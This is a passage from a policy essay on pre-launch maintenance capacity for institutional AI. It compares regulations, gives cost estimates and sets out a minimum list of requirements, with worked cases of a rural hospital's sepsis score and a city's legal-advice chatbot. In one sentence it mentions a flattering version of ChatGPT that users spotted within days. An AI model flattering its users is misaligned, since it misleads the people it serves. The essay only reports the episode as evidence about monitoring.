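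The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The new text leaves the timing to the bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revision as principles-based and more flexible. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

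The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so each bank must decide for itself how to control them. The most established system of model oversight therefore does not cover the products that institutions are adopting fastest, and it gives hospitals no tested method to copy when they monitor note-writing tools.

### Proof before launch, and who can do the work

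Some of these rules require proof of maintenance capacity before launch, and others only regulate conduct afterwards. They also differ in whether the party with the duty can carry it out.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Proof of capacity before launch | Can the party with the duty perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | In part: competent overseers, and a prior assessment for many public uses | In part: it sees the outcomes but not the model |
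| EU AI Act, providers | Same dates in practice | Yes, a monitoring plan | In part: it knows the model but needs deployers' data |
| M-25-21, US agencies | In force, deadline passed in April 2026 | In part: tests, costs and a review schedule, but no proof of staffing | Often only with the vendor's help |
| Canada's directive | In force | In part: a monitoring process, and a contingency plan at high impact levels | Usually, if the department controls the system |
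| FDA change plans | Available, optional | Yes, for the manufacturer's updates | Yes |
| FDA injury reports | In force | No | Only if staff connect the harm with the device |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | No | Large hospitals can, small ones often can't |
| US bank guidance | Current, not enforceable | Normally validation before first use | Yes, in large banks |

None of these rules requires a deployer to prove before launch that it has enough monitoring staff, a tested off switch and a working fallback. Canada comes close to requiring this for the fallback. In the EU, many public bodies will have to assess a stand-alone high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, a duty that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists under the amended Act. The assessment must describe the human oversight and what the body will do if a risk materialises.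 A hospital doesn't need to do this assessment for a score that is regulated as a medical device.

A written description of oversight is also weaker evidence than a demonstration. IAPP points out that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A hospital could produce such a record before launch by running a drill.

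The EU's division of labour between vendor and deployer is reasonable in principle, but the deployer must monitor the system based on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions state that missing blood results should stay below 5% and explain how to count them, a small hospital can comply in a few minutes a day. If they only recommend "regular performance monitoring", the hospital still has to monitor the system but doesn't know how.

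American agencies have a similar problem. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal systems for which agencies gave this information. The memorandum still makes the agency responsible for monitoring. Before launch, an agency without access to the underlying model can test it by querying it and observing the answers, or by sending the vendor test data and getting back the results. Both methods require someone who can judge the results. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, officials at five agencies named access to experts and continuous evaluation among their difficulties in buying AI.

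Deployers can reduce this mismatch through their contracts. OMB encourages agencies to consider terms on performance monitoring and continuous improvement, but doesn't require them. The law gives private American hospitals even less help, so a hospital may have no right to a vendor's monitoring results unless it negotiated that right before signing.

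## Should an institution deploy what it cannot maintain?

The law seldom makes an institution prove before launch that it can maintain an AI system, so most hospitals and agencies have to decide for themselves whether to wait until they can. The idea that a launch plan should include maintenance goes back to at least 1975. Morley and colleagues cite eight stages that Shortliffe and Davis set out that year for introducing medical decision software, the last of which is to release it with plans for maintenance and updating. Under the stronger claim that an institution should not deploy what it cannot maintain, a plan is not enough, because a hospital can write one without having the staff or authority to carry it out.

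### The argument

The claim that an institution should secure maintenance capacity before it deploys a system rests on four premises:

1. A system that was safe at launch can become harmful without visible signs.
2. Only sustained work reveals and corrects this harm in time.
3. Institutions seldom add that work after launch.
4. The harm an unmaintained system may do matters more than the benefit lost by waiting.

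There is strong evidence that systems can get worse without visible signs. Calibration declined in all four systems that Kopanitsa followed, and a changed laboratory code or nursing form raises no error message. The extent of harm to patients is less certain, since most models in the long studies continued to rank patients well.

There is weaker evidence that only sustained work reveals such faults. Routine checks found the missing troponin results at Mayo and the fall in coding accuracy at UW Health. MiDAS accused thousands of people before outsiders forced a change. But users noticed the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, so complaints can be enough to reveal a fault that is easy to see. Nobody has compared the harm done by similar systems with and without maintenance.

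The claim that institutions seldom add monitoring later is mostly an inference. More than 40% of the American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 didn't report monitoring most of their models. Fang and colleagues write that most deployed AI systems in radiology lack robust performance monitoring, and Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. These findings each cover a single point in time, so they can't show how many hospitals add monitoring in later years. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, give a reason to expect that few do. Gaps in staffing or funding often emerge only after a pilot has started, when the institution has committed resources and a reversal is politically difficult.

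The fourth premise is a value judgement, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an unmaintained system can still do more good than harm. Suppose a system helps b people a month for m months, then fails and harms h people a month for d months until someone stops it. Compared with never using it,

net benefit = b × m − h × d

In the earlier example of ten hospitals, a working deterioration score helped eight patients a month and a failed one harmed four. A score that worked for two years would help 192 patients (8 × 24), and would then have to fail unnoticed for four years (4 × 48) to harm as many. A hospital with a good score and no monitoring could therefore do better than one with no score. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that wrongly accuses people from its first day, because it has no earlier benefit to offset the harm.

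An institution that has never measured its system doesn't know b, m or h. The system may not even work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The small hospital's defence of an unmaintained score works only if the score is good, and the hospital lacks some of the capacity it would need to check.

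### Objections and replies

**AI needs monitoring even though the work it replaces often goes unmonitored.** A hospital may never have measured how often its nurses overlook a patient who is getting worse, so it can seem unfair to demand such measurement of software. A score needn't be perfect, and only has to do better than the ward does without it. But a fault in a score can affect every patient on every shift, whereas nurses make different mistakes and colleagues catch some of them. If one of 20 nurses forms a bad habit, about 5% of the ward's work suffers, while the double correction halved every score in the hospital. A hospital that measures its old practice before launch will also know whether the score does better or worse.

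**The rule would deny useful tools to poor and rural institutions.** This could be a real loss. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study in which mortality fell by 18% after a health system combined Epic's deterioration score with automatic alerts to its response teams. The median critical access hospital had 2.9 inpatients a day in 2024, according to the Flex Monitoring Team's *2025 National CAH Quality Inventory & Assessment National Report*. At three days per stay, that is about 350 admissions a year. If 2% of those patients die, an 18% reduction would save about one life a year (350 × 0.02 × 0.18 = 1.3).

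But a hospital with three inpatients may have no response team to alert, so it can't count on the same benefit. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) concludes from its cases that AI strengthens the capacity an institution already has but can't replace missing staff or structures. Robots raise the same problem. In Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots their own staff can maintain* (2026), Beth Ripley of the US Department of Veterans Affairs names repair capacity as a barrier to expansion.

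The better answer is to pay for maintenance. Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports that an Oklahoma researcher wants investment in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, expect the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program to bring many AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve care there. If none of that money goes to maintenance, the program will create the unmaintained systems that the rule is meant to prevent. The rule still puts hospitals that get no such help at a real disadvantage, and no reply removes that disadvantage.

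It is largely true that stable or low-stakes tools don't need maintenance and monitoring capacity. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) suggests that a low-stakes drafting aid may need only a brief rationale, while a system that contributes to consequential certification needs direct evidence and continued monitoring. But an institution can't assume that a model is stable. The German hospital models were fairly stable, which researchers established by testing them on later years of records. The stakes can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them, as when the bed managers began using the deterioration score to plan staffing. Even a minor tool therefore needs an owner, a place on the institution's list of systems and a review date.

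**Monitoring can become paperwork.** New York's staff wrote weekly reports listing wrong answers from the city's chatbot, but the chatbot stayed online. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers can generally meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to update risk assessments with periodic reports, which may not let regulators monitor an agent effectively. A long list of duties can also backfire. In the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a Microsoft-sponsored discussion among rural hospital leaders, Aaron Grigg of Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon warns that heavy governance slows a hospital down and leads clinicians to use unapproved tools. Both problems are reasons to keep requirements few and to test them by demonstration rather than rely on written procedures. For example, a drill can show whether the night shift can find the switch.

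**An institution can build some capacity while the system runs.** Staff learn which alerts to distrust only by working with them, for example. Other capacity is hard or impossible to add later. A hospital can't get a clean baseline once a response team acts on the system's score. Still, not every gap has to prevent a launch. Legara and colleagues sort gaps into those that block deployment, those that limit it to a pilot and those that an institution can watch while it goes ahead. Data sharing that may be illegal could block deployment, while a shortage of trained operators might justify a pilot with tighter safeguards.

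### The case for targeted surveillance

Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue in the Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* for less monitoring, better targeted. Devices would get extra surveillance if they could cause serious harm and were also unpredictable, meaning they can give different outputs for identical inputs. Existing safety reporting would cover the rest.

For models that keep learning after the sale, the manufacturer would repeat, after one, three, six and twelve months and then once a year, the tests it submitted to the FDA. The test cases and their correct answers already exist, so the hospital wouldn't need to pay specialists to prepare new ones. For systems such as language models, whose outputs vary by design, hospitals would track errors in use. All the results would go into a shared registry, where a manufacturer could see whether a problem affected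 one hospital or many.

They object to heavier schemes mainly because of cost. Most hospitals can't hire the experts that a local testing unit would need. If every hospital validated the same product separately, the national bill could greatly exceed the cost of developing it. This is a good argument against any rule that makes each hospital do all its own monitoring.

Paragon's motto is "Reforming Government. Empowering Patients." It proposes a voluntary approach and considers both excessive regulation and faulty devices dangerous to patients. Pencina is also chief data scientist at Duke Health, so the proposal doesn't come only from critics of regulation.

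The proposal's main weakness is that it could exempt a sepsis score from the extra surveillance because the score is fixed, meaning it always gives the same output for the same inputs. The score would then get that surveillance only if something else about it, such as unrepresentative training data, raised concern. Yet the models that lost calibration in the long studies were fixed. Repeating the manufacturer's tests on such a model would produce the same result every year, even if half the hospital's blood results had gone missing. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own test data, but that brings back some of the cost they want to avoid. The shared registry would be useful for fixed models too, if hospitals sent it results from their own patients.

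### Alternatives to a strict bar

| Alternative | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements scaled to risk | A light check for a scheduling tool, a full one for a sepsis score | Staff can rate a system too low, or its use can change |
| Time-limited approval | A launch now, with a stop on a set date unless someone renews it | A failing system can run until that date |
| Borrowed capacity | Use of a vendor's or larger hospital's analysts | Outsiders can miss local faults, and the borrower loses some control |
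| Limited launch | A trial on one ward, or with scores that staff can't see | Few cases, and pilots can last for years |

Scaling requirements to risk is the most common of these. Schneck Medical Center in Indiana puts every tool that directly affects patient care in its highest risk class, its chief executive says in *Closing the Digital Divide*, and it revalidates all its AI tools every year. The classification matters a great deal, and the people who classify tools may have an interest in the result. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association supports monitoring based on risk but asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools. That exemption could cover some sepsis and deterioration scores, although they influence urgent treatment.

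In the same letter, the association says that rural and critical access hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that vendors should be responsible for the integrity of what they sell. The association represents hospitals, which would save money if vendors did more, but vendors are better placed to do part of this work.

Small hospitals already borrow capacity. Iowa Specialty Hospital gets its records system through a larger institution and benefits from the University of Iowa's oversight and evaluation of vendors. Grande Ronde has a similar arrangement, but Grigg says the host sometimes switches on tools without a process for local input and must approve any tools the hospital wants to add. A hospital that borrows monitoring should keep the right to refuse a tool or stop using it.

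Limited launches have the advantage of producing local evidence. Legara and colleagues describe two AI projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for early learning risks in recordings of speech. The team behind the first had an early model within two months but needed more than six further months to arrange data collection at other schools. The second was still in a limited pilot when Legara and colleagues wrote. Before any broader launch, reviewers required referral pathways, monitoring procedures and a plan for changes of leadership, among other things. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that two cases can't validate a framework, but the cases show that a public body can hold back a promising system.

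A phased launch without monitoring would be little better than a full one. The National Health Council, a US patient organisation, told the FDA that any phased approval must come with strong monitoring after launch. The four alternatives work best together. Risk can determine how much an institution must do, and borrowed capacity can fill some of the gaps. A limited launch gives the institution time to collect data on outcomes, and an expiry date keeps the trial from becoming permanent.

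### A minimum set of requirements

Requiring a full monitoring team would exclude most small institutions, and the evidence doesn't justify it. The evidence does support a shorter list of requirements for systems that can seriously harm people. An institution should meet all of these before launch, but it can rely on other organisations for some of them.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Test of compliance |
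|---|---|---|
| Named owner able to stop the system | Michigan and Australia kept faulty systems because those in charge wanted them | The owner or a deputy on duty stops a test copy without asking permission, and someone outside the team can also order a stop |
| Inventory with versions | Hosted models can change without notice, and forgotten local corrections can distort a new version | Staff name the running version and every local change within an hour |
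| Baseline | A later test alone can't distinguish decay from a model that was always poor | A dated record gives accuracy, alert volume and missing inputs, and results without the system |
| Logs | Anthropic found a fourth security incident in records that its first search had missed | Staff list everyone the system scored or advised in a chosen week |
| Labels or sampled review | New York's office and its auditors couldn't agree on how accurate the chatbot was | An outsider reproduces the latest error rate from stored cases |
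| Limits tied to actions | Nobody acted on 97 warning emails at Knight Capital | A false reading beyond the limit brings the planned response on time |
| Re-testing after changes | A new template cut coding accuracy at UW Health from 79% to 35% | Every change has a test result dated before it went live |
| Rehearsed stop and fallback | An automatic stop failed at OpenAI in September 2026 | In a drill within the past year, staff switched the system off and kept working |
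| Route to remedy | Owners of abandoned systems seldom reconsidered past decisions | A test complaint reaches someone who can reverse the decision |
| Review date | New York's chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after reports of illegal advice | The system goes off on the date unless someone signs a renewal |
| Funding for the system's life | Systems can work in a pilot and then lack money for upkeep | The budget covers monitoring, re-testing and retirement until the planned end |

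The evidence for these items is uneven. The need for logs, a baseline and re-testing follows almost directly from how the faults arose, because without them staff couldn't have traced or recognised the faults. Several large public failures support the need for authority to stop a system. The case for a review date and lifetime funding depends more on judgement, since no study has compared institutions that have them with institutions that don't. No one has tested the full set either.

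Other lists overlap with this one. IHI proposes that health systems at least require monitoring at a fixed interval, name the measures to report, and set thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) adds logs and a fallback for algorithms that make decisions during a digital health programme, because their failures can spread quickly without being noticed.

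A small hospital can put much of the list in writing. Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* describes North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Vermont without a data science department. Anyone there who wants a new tool fills in a form that names the tool's business owner, data, risks and cost. Vendors answer questions about validation, maintenance and drift. The hospital re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades, with a faster route for administrative tools. The article doesn't report whether the process has caught a failing tool. Dale co-chairs the hospital's AI committee, and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article.

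Outcome labels are the only item that can't be complete at launch. The institution still needs a working way to collect them or to review a sample of cases by then, and it can use a limited launch to gather the first results.

### A 25-bed hospital with a sepsis score

Suppose a 25-bed rural hospital wants to use a vendor's sepsis score in its emergency department and on its ward. A larger hospital hosts its records system. The table compares the rural hospital with a city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about local rules.

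| | 25-bed hospital | City |
|---|---|---|
| Can meet alone | Named owner, limits tied to actions, route to remedy, review date | Named owner, baseline, sampled review, limits tied to actions, re-testing, rehearsed stop and fallback, route to remedy, review date, funding |
| Can meet with help | Baseline, logs, sampled review, rehearsed stop and fallback | Logs |
| Must obtain mainly from others | Version information, re-testing after changes, and perhaps funding | Version information |

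The hospital's main difficulty is its small number of cases. The median critical access hospital has 5,467 emergency visits a year. If 1% of those patients have sepsis, that is about 55 cases, and collecting the 200 suggested for a precise calibration curve would take more than three and a half years. Some hospitals see far fewer. In the older national data in *The Effect of Hospital Volume on Mortality in Patients Admitted with Severe Sepsis*, most patients at hospitals with ten or fewer severe cases a year were in rural hospitals. At ten cases a year, collecting 200 would take 20 years.

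An institution that can't maintain a model can't rely on published accuracy figures instead. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's tools did worse in outside tests than in the company's own reports, and that the results varied widely. The second version of Epic's sepsis model looks better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays, but also large differences between institutions and many false alerts. The stays came from four major health systems, which may have little in common with a rural ward.

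The second version is also trained on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Local training suits a large hospital, but 55 cases a year are too few to train a complex model well. The 25-bed hospital would need a version trained on pooled data from similar hospitals or on its host's patients. It would then need evidence that this version works on its own patients.

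Small numbers do make one kind of monitoring easier, because staff can read every case. A nurse or doctor could spend 15 minutes on each of the 55 sepsis cases, or about 14 hours a year, checking whether the score flagged the patient before treatment began and whether any inputs were missing. If the score flagged 44 of the 55, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. The hospital couldn't distinguish 80% from 75%, but it would notice a fall to 40%.

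Weekly checks of alert volume and missing results, at ten minutes each, would add about nine hours. Two half-day drills and ten hours for the vendor's reports and the annual review would bring the total to about 40 hours, or one working week a year. The estimate leaves out repairs and the time staff spend answering alerts. It also assumes that the host or vendor does the statistical work and gives the hospital its share of the results.

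The contract has to require the vendor to provide past scores, give notice of changes, and test each new version on pooled data from small hospitals before release. It also has to require the host to let the hospital silence the alerts at any hour. As a fallback, nurses need a short sepsis checklist that they still use often enough to know it. If the hospital can't fund its 40 hours and the vendor's fees until the contract ends, it needs a grant or a cheaper shared arrangement.

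The hospital shouldn't deploy the score if the vendor refuses to provide past scores or notice of new versions, if nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop using it, or if there is no evidence from comparable hospitals. In the last case, the hospital could first run the score for a year without showing it to staff. This trial would reveal faults in the data feed, the number of alerts and any gross failure, without changing patients' care. If the hospital then shows the score to staff, its approval should expire after another year.

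### A city's advice chatbot

The city has far more cases and many more ways to check them. It can also meet nearly every requirement with its own staff, so it has less excuse for failing to meet them. New York's experience suggests that a city is more likely to lack the will to act on what it finds.

Before launch, city lawyers would write perhaps 300 test questions with correct answers, including questions on subjects where a wrong answer could lead someone to break the law. Staff would ask each question several times in different words, because small changes in wording altered the New York chatbot's answers. When the law changes, such as when the minimum wage rises, some of the answers in the test set become wrong, so someone has to update the set and re-test the chatbot on the day the new law takes effect.

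After launch, a person who knows city law would read 100 randomly chosen answers a month, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. The sample would almost certainly include an error if 5% of all answers were wrong, but could easily include none if 1% were. With 1,100 questions a month, as in New York, even a 1% error rate means 11 wrong answers, so the city would also need to check extra answers on risky subjects such as wages and evictions.

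The limits should specify actions in advance so that nobody has to debate them. If the chatbot advises something illegal, the owner blocks that subject the same day. If it happens again within a month, the chatbot goes offline and its page sends users to the city's website and telephone line. The city should also let an auditor or its legal department order a shutdown, because New York's technology office could reject every recommendation its auditors made.

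Mistakes are harder for the city to remedy than for the hospital, because many of the chatbot's users are anonymous. The chatbot could give each conversation a reference number and invite users to leave an email address for corrections. The city could also publish a list of the chatbot's wrong answers and the dates it gave them. If a shop owner is fined for following one of those answers, an official needs the power to cancel the fine.

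Knowing which version of the language model is running is the one thing the city can't secure without the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to keep the version fixed, give notice before retiring it, and allow time to test its replacement. If the supplier won't agree, the city could run a few dozen test questions every day and switch the chatbot off when the answers change.

A city shouldn't launch a chatbot that gives legal advice if no one who knows the law will check its answers, or if no official can remedy the harm from a wrong answer. It could instead offer a tool that finds the relevant official page and shows the text unchanged. The tool might still pick the wrong page, so it would need an owner and occasional checks, but users could read the rule for themselves.
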